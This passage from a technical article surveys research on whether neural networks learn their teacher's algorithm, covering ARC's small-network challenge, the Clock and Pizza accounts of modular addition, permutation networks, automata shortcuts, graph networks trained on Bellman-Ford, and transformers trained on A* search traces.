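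In other ways the standard is lenient. An estimate does not have to be a proof, which would need to allow for the worst possible interaction between every pair of parts. It also does not have to make sense to a person. ARC expects that the explanation of a large network could be as long and as incomprehensible as the network itself, and that an algorithm would read it. A network could therefore pass ARC's test even if nobody could state the rule it had learned.

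### Progress on the challenge

Martin Keane gives the most detailed further analysis of the 432-parameter network in the comments on ARC's post. When he set every number in the list to zero except the two largest, the network's accuracy rose to 100%, so its mistakes seem to come from interference by the other eight numbers. Switching off almost any neuron badly reduced accuracy, so the 11 neurons that ARC could not read do contribute to the network's performance.

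Keane also has an account of how the network stores positions, which the running maximum does not explain. With each step, the activation vector moves along a spiral, and V converts its angle into a position. The spiral has much the same shape whether the largest number comes before or after the second-largest. A smaller shift, about a quarter of the size, moves the answer away from the position of the largest number and towards that of the second-largest.

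This is a real advance, but the account covers 90 cases separately. Once one knows which neurons are active at each step, the whole calculation reduces to multiplication and addition, and Keane worked out a version of it for each pair of positions that the two largest numbers can occupy. The account does not yet include a way to derive the network's accuracy from its weights, which the challenge requires. ARC had announced no solution by November 2026.

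ARC has made more progress with untrained networks. Its *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) studies networks with random weights and layers that run in sequence. The method starts from the distribution of the inputs and calculates the averages, spreads and correlations of the activations layer by layer. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it was more accurate than sampling over a wide range of amounts of computation, and sometimes reached the same error with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic.

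Those networks have more than 300,000 weights, so size alone can't explain why the 432-parameter network is difficult. In a wide random network, the activations stay close to a bell curve, and a few simple statistics capture most of the departures from it. Training can make particular, more complicated departures important, and the method doesn't identify which ones to track. ARC also expects recurrent networks to be much harder than layered ones, even when their weights are random, because they reuse the same weights at every step. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* describes a 2026 contest, with at least $100,000 in prizes, that covers random layered networks and not AlgZoo.

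Nobody yet understands trained networks as well as random ones. One ARC researcher wrote in 2026 that ARC did not fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

### Why the difficulty is general

The training loss doesn't measure how readable a network's parts are, so a tidy running maximum and a tangle of 11 neurons have the same loss if they lead to the same scores. Training also doesn't reliably find the cleanest solution, as the greater accuracy of the handmade networks shows. Anyone explaining the trained network therefore has to cover its imperfections as well as its method.

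Knowing the rule that produced a network's training labels may not make the network easier to read. *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges* describes a small transformer that the researcher Stephen Casper set as a puzzle. The solvers worked out how the network labels its inputs but could not recover the rule behind its training labels, and they argue that the network never learned it.

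Many different weight settings also compute the same function. One can list the larger network's 16 neurons in any of about 21 trillion orders, and rescale each by any positive factor, without changing the network's answers. ARC easily removed the differences in scale before it started reading, but differences of method are harder to remove. Barak and co-authors (2021) analysed a two-neuron network without ReLU that starts at the point (1, 0) and has to reach (0, 1) after a fixed number of steps. With three steps, it can get there by turning 30 degrees each time, or by turning 150 degrees each time and going round more than once. There are also continuous families of other solutions. Researchers have read networks trained on modular addition much more fully, but IAIFI, a research institute for AI and physics, reports that even these networks learn different algorithms from one another.

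A single neuron can also have several jobs. Neuron 2 helps to carry the running maximum forward, and its one-step delay gives neuron 6 the maximum without the previous number. The label "running-maximum neuron" would describe only the first of these jobs. The spiral and the shift in Keane's account likewise occupy the same few directions in the space of activations, so one can't divide the neurons between them. A shortage of neurons probably encourages this sharing, since ARC's clean design needed 22 and the trained network has 16.

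Going through the cases one by one would avoid the need to name any parts, but each extra step multiplies the possible combinations of active neurons. With 16 neurons, one more number in the list multiplies the upper limit on these combinations by 65,536. The work is manageable only if many cases can be treated as one, which requires knowing which differences between them don't matter. ARC could use approximate symmetries to do this in the 32-parameter network, but nobody has found enough symmetries in the 432-parameter network.

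## Does the network use the teacher's algorithm or a different one?

Researchers have compared a student's method with its teacher's most thoroughly on modular addition. The teacher takes two numbers from 0 to p − 1, adds them, and subtracts p if the sum is p or more. With p = 7, 5 + 4 makes 9, so the answer is 2. The networks that researchers have analyzed use waves instead of these steps, and researchers have disagreed since 2023 about exactly how.

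### Adding angles

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for p = 113. A transformer stores a learned vector (an *embedding*) for each number it can receive. Here the embeddings place the numbers on several circles. On a circle of frequency f, the number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πf/p, so its coordinates are cos(wa) and sin(wa). At frequency 1 the numbers go round in order, like the hours on a clock. At frequency 2 each step is twice as large, so the sequence goes round twice.

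According to Nanda and colleagues, the attention heads and neurons then add the two angles by means of two school identities:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

The network needs no separate step to take the remainder, because an angle that passes a full turn starts again from zero. It doesn't compute the teacher's intermediate sum, 9 in the example, or compare that sum with p.

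The last step scores each candidate answer c by turning the point back through c's angle:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))·sin(wc)

For each c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants that the output weights can store, so this step needs only multiplication by weights and addition. The result is 1 for the right answer and less for every other. The network adds up the results from all its circles:

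score(c) = sum over frequencies f of cos(2πf(a+b−c)/p)

For 5 + 4 with p = 7, the scores are:

| Candidate answer | f = 1 | f = 2 | f = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (right) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

With frequency 1 alone, the right answer scores only 0.38 higher than the next-best answers. With all three frequencies the margin is 3.5, because a candidate that is close to the right answer on one circle is far from it on another. The extra circles matter more when the modulus is larger. For p = 113, a single frequency gives a margin of 0.0015. The trained network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which would give a margin of about 2.4 if they all had equal weight.

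Nanda and colleagues used *ablation* to test whether the network adds angles, since circles in the embeddings don't prove that it does. Ablation means removing part of a network's activations or output and measuring how performance changes. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores raised the loss considerably. Removing everything except those five lowered the loss by 70%, so the rest of the output was apparently noise. If the network adds angles, ten directions in the neurons' combined activations should also matter, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Keeping only those ten halved the loss, while removing them raised it to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 that results from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

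The same network had used another method earlier in training. During the first 1,400 passes through the data, it memorised the training pairs and did badly on the rest. Over the next 8,000 passes, it gradually came to rely on the waves for the training pairs, while test performance hardly moved. Test performance then improved suddenly as the pressure towards small weights removed the memorised answers, a delayed improvement that researchers call *grokking*. Accuracy on the training pairs was perfect almost throughout, so it did not reveal the change in method.

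### Averaging the points

Adding angles requires multiplying a's coordinates by b's, which ReLU neurons are not well suited to do. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks with p = 59 and found that some avoid the multiplication. They named the angle-adding method the Clock and the alternative the Pizza.

The Pizza method also starts with numbers on a circle, but it takes the midpoint of the two points:

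midpoint = cos(w(a−b)/2) × (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

The bracket is a point at half the angle of a + b. The factor in front can move the midpoint closer to the centre or flip it to the opposite side, but the midpoint stays on the line through the centre and that point. With p = 7 and frequency 1, the pairs (1, 1), (5, 4), (0, 2) and (6, 3) all have the answer 2. Their midpoints lie on one line, at distances of 1.00, 0.90, 0.62 and 0.22 from the centre, with the first and third on one side and the second and fourth on the other. Each answer has its own line, and the lines divide the disc into slices.

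To read off the answer, the network has to double the angle and ignore which side of the centre the midpoint is on. Absolute values do both, since |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. They are also easy for neurons to produce, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The score at each frequency is then approximately

|cos(πf(a−b)/p)| · cos(2πf(a+b−c)/p)

which is the Clock's score times the midpoint's distance from the centre. The weak spot is a pair on nearly opposite sides of the circle, whose midpoint is close to the centre, where all the slices meet. For 6 and 3, frequency 1 puts the right answer ahead by only 0.08. Frequencies 2 and 3 place the two numbers differently, and all three together give a lead of 1.5, still well short of the Clock's 3.5. When Zhong and colleagues left a trained Pizza network with only one of its circles, it got 32.8% of sums right. With three circles it got 91.4%.

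"The Clock and the Pizza" uses two measurements to tell the methods apart. The first, *gradient symmetricity*, compares how an answer's score responds to a small change in a's embedding and to the same change in b's. In the Pizza, only the sum of the two embeddings matters, so the responses are identical. In the Clock, the effect of changing one embedding depends on the other. On a scale where 100% means full agreement, the example Pizza network measured 99.4% and the example Clock network measured 33.4%.

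The second, *distance irrelevance*, measures whether the right answer's score depends on the difference a − b. It is the typical spread of these scores among pairs with the same difference, divided by their spread among all pairs. A value near 0 means that the difference almost completely determines the score, as the Pizza formula predicts. The value was 0.17 for the Pizza network and 0.85 for the Clock network.

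The two networks had the same task and nearly the same design, but the Clock network used ordinary attention, while the Pizza network gave every position the same fixed weight. Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks at different attention rates, where the rate is the share of attention that is learned rather than fixed. Low rates mostly produced Pizzas and high rates Clocks, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. Wider networks needed a higher rate to become Clocks. Zhong and colleagues' explanation is that attention can multiply one input-dependent quantity by another, which the Clock needs, while widening a network mainly strengthens its ordinary layers.

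Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer networks with perfect accuracy had embeddings that passed a strict test for circles, and for deeper ones the figure was 6% to 12%. The others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left them for later study. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes the circular layout as a robust regularity across studies of modular addition, but that regularity may partly reflect which networks researchers chose to explain.

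### An approximate Chinese remainder theorem

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the Clock and the Pizza are two ways of carrying out one abstract algorithm, based on the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. Suppose a number from 0 to 90 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is on both lists. Each list is a *coset*, a set of numbers that share a remainder.

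The theorem works here because 91 is 7 × 13. A prime modulus such as 59 or 113 can't be split up this way, so McCracken and colleagues loosen the definition. Take a modulus n and a frequency f that has no factor in common with it. The step size d is the number for which f·d leaves remainder 1 on division by n, and numbers that are d apart are then neighbours on the circle of frequency f. An *approximate coset* around c is a run of neighbours:

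{c − k₁d, …, c − d, c, c + d, …, c + k₂d}

With n = 7, the step sizes for frequencies 1, 2 and 3 are 1, 4 and 5. Going one step each way from the answer 2 gives {1, 2, 3}, {5, 2, 6} and {4, 2, 0}. These are the candidates with positive scores in the first three columns of the table above, and 2 is the only number in all three sets. A network adds up the scores rather than literally intersecting the sets, and the only candidate with a positive score at every frequency gets the highest total.

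This view leads to a prediction about how many frequencies a network needs. Each extra frequency, chosen at random, leaves only a fraction of the wrong answers still close to the right one, so the number required should grow like the logarithm of n. McCracken and colleagues prove that m random frequencies give the right answer a lead of more than δm, with probability at least ρ, if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

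The right answer's score is m, so δ is the lead as a share of the maximum score. Four frequencies are enough for an even chance of a lead above 10% when n is 59, and eight are enough when n is 5,900.

McCracken and colleagues then counted the frequencies in trained Clocks, Pizzas and networks without attention, for prime and composite moduli of widely different sizes. Logarithmic curves fitted the counts closely. Networks trained with n = 66 were also more likely to learn frequencies that divide 66, for which the cosets are exact. In networks without attention, replacing every neuron's input with a fitted sum of waves left accuracy at 100% under a wide range of training settings. Some of the networks with non-circular embeddings may therefore be less unusual than they look, since a mixture of several waves can form a complicated curve.

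The logarithmic growth is good evidence that these networks have something in common, but the theorem shows only that so few frequencies suffice, not why training would stop there. Networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embeddings learn about n/2 frequencies, and McCracken and colleagues do not know why adding embeddings or a second layer cuts the number so sharply. For a prime modulus, the unified account also keeps little of the Chinese remainder theorem beyond the idea of combining several rough clues. To predict which sums are hardest for a network, one would still need to know whether it uses the Pizza algorithm, which does poorly on opposite pairs.

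### Do the Clock and the Pizza share one geometry?

Several of the same researchers made a more concrete claim in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025). They grouped the neurons by frequency and used the neurons' values just before ReLU to plot one point for each pair (a, b). If attention had already added the angles, all pairs with the same answer would land on the same point, and the points would form a circle. If it had only averaged the embeddings, the points would fill a disc.

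They found discs in both kinds of network, including a Clock and a Pizza that they downloaded from Zhong and colleagues' collection. In each, two directions accounted for more than 99% of the variation. The Clock's neurons responded most strongly when a and b were close together, a pattern that had been expected to distinguish the Pizza from the Clock.

Their explanation starts with a typical neuron's input, cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ), where φ and ψ are learned shifts. The points must form a disc if the two shifts are equal in every neuron, and they form a torus, the surface of a doughnut, if the shifts are independent. Flattening that torus in the right way gives the disc. Networks that receive the two embeddings side by side instead of added together do form a torus. Neither case gives the Clock's circle, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but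 does not arise naturally.

This is strong evidence against the idea that attention adds the angles before the neurons do anything, but weaker evidence against the rest of the Clock account. Nanda and colleagues found waves in a + b in the neurons' outputs, after ReLU, and their results from ablating those waves still hold. A shared disc also doesn't explain why Zhong and colleagues' two networks scored 0.17 and 0.85 on distance irrelevance. Most likely, both kinds of network begin by combining the embeddings in the same way, and differ in how much the later steps even out the differences between pairs.

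### The same dispute over permutations

A similar argument concerns networks that learn to combine permutations. There are 120 ways to rearrange five objects, and doing one rearrangement and then another always has the same effect as a single one of the 120. The network receives two permutations, a and b, and has to name their combination, ab. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026), one of the latest studies to use this task, trains the network on 40% of the 14,400 pairs and tests it on new pairings of permutations it has already seen.

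Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network multiplies matrices. A *representation* ρ assigns a matrix to each permutation so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the permutations. The simplest useful one assigns 1 to permutations made of an even number of swaps and −1 to the rest. On this account, the network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them, and scores each candidate answer c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ undoes c. If c is correct, this product is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(w(a+b−c)), so the Clock is a special case.

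The evidence looked good. Two representations accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the main network's scores. Chughtai and colleagues recovered the product matrices from the neurons almost exactly. Removing the larger representation's product raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment and reached a different conclusion. Their account can be illustrated with five cards shuffled twice. The card that starts in first place finishes in fifth if the first shuffle puts it in the place from which the second shuffle moves a card to fifth. A neuron can check this by giving the five places the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 for one shuffle, and the same values with opposite signs for the other. The two values sum to zero exactly when the places match. The shuffles that send the first card to fifth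 place form a coset, and 25 such checks, one for each pair of starting and finishing places, identify the combined shuffle.

Stander and colleagues found neurons of this type, and others built on different families of cosets, in over 200 networks. They also tested predictions specific to this account. Reversing the sign of one shuffle's values should ruin the cancellation, while reversing both should do no harm, and accuracy fell to 0% in the first case and stayed at 100% in the second. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value should help, because a neuron needs to indicate only whether the sum is zero, and this change lowered the loss.

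They found no sign of matrix multiplication except in the simple case where the matrices are just 1 and −1. They also explained why the scores had followed the traces. A candidate's score rises with the number of cosets it shares with the right answer, and that number is correlated with the trace. So one of the main observations supporting the matrix account fits the coset account equally well.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both accounts were incomplete. The networks learn a small set of vectors, and the representation's matrices rearrange these vectors among themselves. For five objects, one such set is five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. Researchers could see both structures because the vectors lie in the space on which the matrices act, and knowing where one vector goes is the same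 as knowing a coset. Using this description, Wu and colleagues proved that accuracy was at least 95% for 45% of their networks, while neither earlier account gave them a useful guarantee. They call the result a step towards unifying the two accounts, which seems right, since more than half of the networks were left without a guarantee that strong.

### When do two networks use the same algorithm?

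The *universality hypothesis* underlies both disputes. It holds that networks trained on similar tasks learn similar features and circuits. Chughtai and colleagues distinguish a strong version, in which the same features recur, from a weak one, in which only the general method does. Their evidence favours the weak version. Across 50 training runs that differed only in their random starting point, networks learned different representations, and different numbers of them.

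The same general method seems to appear in other settings. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports periodic features and trigonometric identities in an image generator that learned to add numbers shown as pictures. McCracken and colleagues conjecture that exact or approximate cosets will appear in networks trained on any group, the mathematical family that includes both modular addition and permutations. But they tested only modular addition, relied on Stander and colleagues for permutations, and did not examine the many other groups.

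Whether two networks use the same algorithm depends on which differences we ignore. If we compare only outputs, every perfect student uses the teacher's algorithm, but if we compare every weight, almost no two networks use the same one. Marr's algorithmic level lies between these extremes, and we can define it finely enough to separate the Clock and Pizza algorithms for modular addition or coarsely enough to treat them as one.

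Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a test that doesn't require anyone to describe the algorithm first. Their principle is that two explanations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To compare networks A and B, they make variants of each by altering parts that don't affect its behaviour on the task. They then measure how well a linear map can convert one network's activations into another's, and ask whether A is at least as close to its own variant as it is to B. They ask the same about B and repeat the whole procedure many times. If q(A) and q(B) are the shares of trials in which the answer is yes, then

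congruity = 1 − |q(A) + q(B) − 1|

If each network is always closer to its own variants than to the other network, both shares are 1 and congruity is 0. If the variants and the other network are equally close, both shares are about one half and congruity is near 1.

Sun and Toneva first tested the congruity score on a task with known answers, checking whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six programs, four that sort the list and two that count to find duplicates, and built 100 networks to carry out each one. Networks with the same program had high congruity. The average was 0.43 between networks with different sorting programs and 0.01 between a sorting network and a counting network, so the score also reflected how closely related two methods were.

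They then compared language models completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". Earlier studies had found one circuit for this task in two GPT-2 models and another in the Pythia family. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. Two pairs from different families scored unexpectedly high, and Sun and Toneva can only guess why.

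The test compares activations by linear maps, so it still involves a choice about which differences to ignore. Two modular-addition networks that learned different frequencies would probably fail it, since no linear map turns waves of one frequency into waves of another. But when the modulus is prime, multiplying each input by a suitable constant and taking the remainder renumbers the inputs and turns one network's circle into the other's. McCracken and colleagues use this renumbering to compare neurons, and treat whatever it leaves unchanged as the algorithm.

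## Can training make a network follow the teacher's own steps?

The networks that learned modular addition and permutations were trained only on final answers, so their training did not favour the teacher's steps over any others. Researchers have tried to make networks follow the teacher's steps by training them on a record of those steps, training them to write the steps out as text, and starting from weights that already carry out a known procedure. Each approach has had some success, but a transformer's structure tends to lead it away from a step-by-step method.

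### Shortcuts in place of loops

Many algorithms use loops. To find the parity of a string of bits (whether it contains an even or odd number of ones), a programmer might start with "even" and flip the answer at every 1, which takes one step per bit. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can't use a separate layer for each step of a long loop.

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, showed that a network doesn't have to follow the teacher's steps. They studied finite automata, machines that read a sequence one symbol at a time and have a fixed number of states. The next state depends only on the current state and the symbol. For example, the parity machine has two states, "even" and "odd".

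The shortcut is to combine the effects of the symbols before working out any states. A 1 flips the state and a 0 keeps it. Two flips in a row amount to a keep, and a flip and a keep amount to a flip, so neighbouring effects can merge in pairs:

| Stage | Effects |
|---|---|
| Bits | 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0 |
| Effect of each bit | flip, keep, flip, flip, keep, flip, keep, keep |
| After one round | flip, keep, flip, keep |
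| After two rounds | flip, flip |
| After three rounds | keep |

The state starts as "even" and the combined effect is "keep", so the parity is even. This took three rounds instead of eight steps, and a thousand bits would take ten rounds. For other automata, the effect of a symbol is a small table giving the next state for each current state, and two tables always combine into one. Liu and colleagues proved that a transformer can therefore reproduce T steps of any finite automaton with a number of layers proportional to log T, without becoming impractically wide.

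Some automata allow even shallower shortcuts. Parity needs only one layer, in which attention adds up the ones and the neurons then convert the count, here 4, into "even". But if an automaton's steps can be arbitrary permutations of five objects, the number of layers must grow with the length of the sequence, unless a standard conjecture in complexity theory is false.

These theorems concern what weights can express. To see what transformers learn in practice, Liu and colleagues trained them with up to 16 layers on 19 automata, using random sequences of 100 symbols. For every automaton, including the one for permutations of five objects, the best of 20 training runs exceeded 99% accuracy. With at most 16 layers for 100 symbols, these networks can't have been taking one step per layer.

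The researchers did not fully work out which shortcuts the networks used, but the errors on parity fit the counting method. A random string of 100 bits nearly always has between 35 and 65 ones, so a network that counts gets almost no practice at converting a count of 80 to odd or even. Accuracy fell when the researchers changed the proportion of ones and when they used longer strings. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, stayed at 100% in both tests.

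A transformer did too once Liu and colleagues trained it to write down each state before computing the next and biased its attention towards recent positions. Each written state becomes part of the input for the next pass, so the number of steps can grow with the sequence. The obstacle therefore applies to a single pass, and a network that runs repeatedly can follow a loop.

### Training on every step

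*Neural algorithmic reasoning* is a field that builds such repetition into the network. Its usual tool is the *graph neural network*, which keeps a vector for each node of a graph and repeatedly updates it using the vectors of the node's neighbours. The CLRS benchmark's "hints" provide a target for each update. If an algorithm takes S steps on an input, the training loss is

loss = (1/S) × (error at step 1 + error at step 2 + … + error at step S)

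Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiently Learning Branching Networks for Multitask Algorithmic Reasoning*, give an example with five nodes. Breadth-first search visits all the neighbours of the starting node before going further, while depth-first search follows one route as far as it can and then backs up. The hint at each step lists, for each of the five nodes, the node from which the search reached it. Nodes that the search has not yet reached have their own number:

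| Step | Breadth-first search | Depth-first search |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| 1 | 1, 1, 3, 4, 5 | 1, 1, 3, 4, 5 |
| 2 | 1, 1, 1, 4, 5 | 1, 1, 3, 2, 5 |
| 3 | 1, 1, 1, 2, 5 | 1, 1, 3, 2, 4 |
| 4 | 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 | 1, 1, 1, 2, 4 |

A network trained on these lists has to produce a different sequence of outputs for each search, even though both searches eventually visit every node. *Recursive Algorithmic Reasoning* (2023) explains that during training, the program can also replace the network's predicted hint with the correct one before the next step, so that one early mistake doesn't spoil the rest of the run.

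The evidence on whether hints help is mixed. *SALSA-CLRS* (2023), a larger benchmark built on the same idea, cites several studies in which hints did not necessarily help and one in which they improved results on unfamiliar inputs when used in the right way. *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (2024) cites work that found advantages in training without any hints. Hints also constrain only what the network reports after each step, not how it computes the step.

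The structure of the network matters as well. Xu and co-authors proposed in 2020 that a network learns an algorithm more easily if its parts match the parts of the algorithm, a property called *algorithmic alignment*. The standard example is the Bellman-Ford algorithm, which finds shortest distances from a source. In each round, every node v updates its distance by the rule

new distance of v = minimum over neighbours u of (distance of u + length of the edge from u to v)

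where v counts as its own neighbour, at length 0. Suppose a direct road from A to B is 5 km long, but going through C takes 2 km and then 1 km. With A as the source, B's distance is 5 after the first round and min(5, 2 + 1) = 3 after the second. A graph network that takes a minimum over neighbours already has the loop and the minimum in its design. It only has to learn to add two numbers, whereas a network without this structure would have to learn the whole procedure.

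### A guarantee for Bellman-Ford

Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*, proved that such a network can be certain to have learned the algorithm, under particular conditions. The network must take the minimum over neighbours and have at least as many layers, L, as the number of Bellman-Ford rounds it is learning, K. Its training set must include certain small graphs, mostly simple chains with chosen edge lengths. The loss must also penalise every weight that isn't zero:

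loss = average error + η × (number of non-zero weights)

If each layer contains two small networks that are m layers deep, Bellman-Ford needs mL + mK + K non-zero weights. The chosen training graphs make it impossible to reach an equally low loss in any other way. So if M is the number of nodes in the training graphs that are reachable from the source, and the loss is within ε of its lowest possible value, where

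ε < η < 1 / (2M(mL + mK + K))

then the network's distances on any graph with non-negative edge lengths are within a fraction Mε of what K rounds of Bellman-Ford would give. With K, L and m all equal to 2, the algorithm needs ten non-zero weights, and the error can't exceed 5%. The lowest possible loss is then exactly 10η, so the training loss alone shows whether the guarantee applies. That is unusual, since a good score on training examples normally leaves many rules open.

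The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will reach such a low loss. Counting non-zero weights doesn't give the training program a direction in which to adjust them, so Nerem and colleagues penalised the total size of the weights. Their two-layer network did reach a loss low enough for the theorem to apply. Its test error was 0.006, compared with 0.288 for a network trained without the penalty. They also ran each network three times in a row on graphs with 1,000 nodes, to get six rounds of Bellman-Ford, and the error was 0.0041 with the penalty and 0.0951 without it.

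The weights also showed that the penalised network ran Bellman-Ford with the intermediate distances rescaled. Its first layer multiplied distances and edge lengths by the same constant a, and its second multiplied the incoming distances by 1/a before adding the new edge lengths. Nerem and colleagues had trained the network only on distances after both rounds, so the penalty and the match between the network's structure and the algorithm's were enough to recover the intermediate step without a hint.

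Training works less well for some other algorithms and network designs. In *Mind The Gap*, Saldyt and Kambhampati (2025) wrote breadth-first search, depth-first search and Bellman-Ford directly into the weights of graph networks that use attention, then compared these with trained networks. The handwritten weights prove that such networks can carry out all three algorithms, but training was worse at finding depth-first search than breadth-first search, even after the researchers ruled out differences in the length and complexity of the hints. They suggest that training favours algorithms that can run largely in parallel. Breadth-first search can process many nodes at once, while depth-first search has to remember its route and is thought to be inherently sequential.

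Their networks could learn Bellman-Ford too, but the standard design uses edge lengths only to set attention weights and to produce the final output, so it was unclear where a trained network added up the distances. A surprising amount of the computation turned out to take place in the output stage. A network that works this way would not be copying the algorithm faithfully, even if every answer were right.

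### Written traces of a search

A transformer can write out the teacher's steps as text before it answers. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that does this relies on the steps it writes. Their teacher was A\*, a search algorithm that finds shortest paths. Their models learned from the steps of the search, unlike chess networks that learn only from a search's results.

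In a maze, A\* keeps a list of cells to explore and always takes the one with the lowest value of

f = g + h

where g is the number of steps from the start to the cell and h is the distance from the cell to the goal, ignoring walls. It adds the open neighbours of that cell to the list and repeats until it reaches the goal. The program writes a line each time it adds or removes a cell. If the start is (1, 3) and the goal is (2, 5), the first line is "create 1 3 c0 c3", because the start is 0 steps from itself and 1 + 2 = 3 steps from the goal.

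Valmeekam and colleagues trained transformers with about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes of 30 by 30 cells. Some models learned from mazes with no loops and others from grids with randomly placed walls. Most models learned to write an A\* trace and then the path. A program replayed each trace and marked it invalid if any step was illegal or if the model's path differed from the one found in the trace.

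The researchers also trained models on *swapped* traces. Each training maze kept its correct path but came with the trace of a different maze. In the table, the "caves" are open, looping layouts that none of the models had trained on:

| Training mazes | Training text | Correct paths, familiar mazes | Valid traces among these | Correct paths, caves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No loops | Path only | 10.0% | – | 0.1% |
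| No loops | Correct traces | 79.9% | 97.7% | 0.0% |
| No loops | Swapped traces | 83.3% | 0% | 11.7% |
| Random walls | Correct traces | 56.2% | 81.1% | 62.1% |
| Random walls | Swapped traces | 89.1% | 0% | 95.4% |

Writing a trace helped a lot, even when the trace was about the wrong maze. A second training run of the random-wall models gave the same ranking.

Even the models trained on correct traces did not always depend on them. In about 8% of its responses across all maze types, the no-loops model wrote a trace that obeyed every rule of A\*, then gave a different path from the one in the trace. The connection between traces and answers was also weaker on harder mazes. In a separate experiment with 50,000 mazes, the share of correct paths that came with valid traces fell from 87.9% on mazes as hard as those in training to 51.8% on the hardest.

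Further training that rewarded only correct paths raised the random-wall model's accuracy from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct answers that had valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. That share barely changed in the no-loops model.

A model could follow A\* closely and still fail the check, because one wrong token among thousands makes a trace invalid. The swapped traces are stronger evidence than the invalid ones, since nothing in them could help a reader solve the maze. It is unclear why they help the model. Valmeekam and colleagues speculate that the extra text works like an addition to the prompt that makes a correct answer more likely. *State over Tokens* (2025) argues that such text carries the state of a computation from one pass to the next, in a code that need not match its English meaning. A transformer can also compute something about the maze in its activations while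 it writes an irrelevant line, and use those activations later.

However, the result doesn't hold for every model. Valmeekam and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-8B, a language model already trained on general text. Correct traces beat swapped ones on all five types of maze, by 99.3% to 76.6% on one of them, and swapped traces did worse than no traces on four of the five. The researchers describe this outcome as largely consistent with the first experiment, but it appears not to be. They also note that the model's earlier training may have included maze problems.

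It doesn't hold for every task either. Members of the same research group took part in a follow-up on school-style word problems by Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*. A program can check every step of these problems, because it knows which quantities depend on which others. The models trained on problems with up to 15 operations:

| Training text | Correct answers, up to 15 operations | Correct answers, 20 operations |
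|---|---|---|
| Correct traces | 100.0% | 83.3% |
| Swapped traces | 81.7% | 16.5% |
| Answer only | 87.6% | 18.0% |

Always answering zero would score about 15%, so swapped traces were almost worthless on the longer problems, and the content of the trace clearly mattered here. Scrambling the first 21% or so of each training trace hardly changed accuracy, but scrambling about 29% cut accuracy on problems with 20 operations to 43.5%. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) found that models could do without most of the wording in their written steps if they kept the intermediate results.

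Training on correct traces still did not guarantee correct steps. On problems with 23 operations, 31.6% of the cleanly trained model's correct answers had invalid traces. About half of these traces had no visible mistake in form or arithmetic but used the wrong quantity somewhere. The answer can still be right if, for example, the wrong quantity and the right one are both 21.

Such problems may not show up in the training loss. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026), a model trained on A\*-style traces for a number puzzle made arithmetic errors and contradicted its own earlier steps even though its loss was stable. The model first needed training on random sequences of valid steps.

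### Starting from a known procedure

Researchers can write a known procedure into a network's weights and train from there, instead of hoping that training will find the procedure or extracting a program from the network afterwards. The two studies below do this, using a training signal that doesn't come from the procedure.

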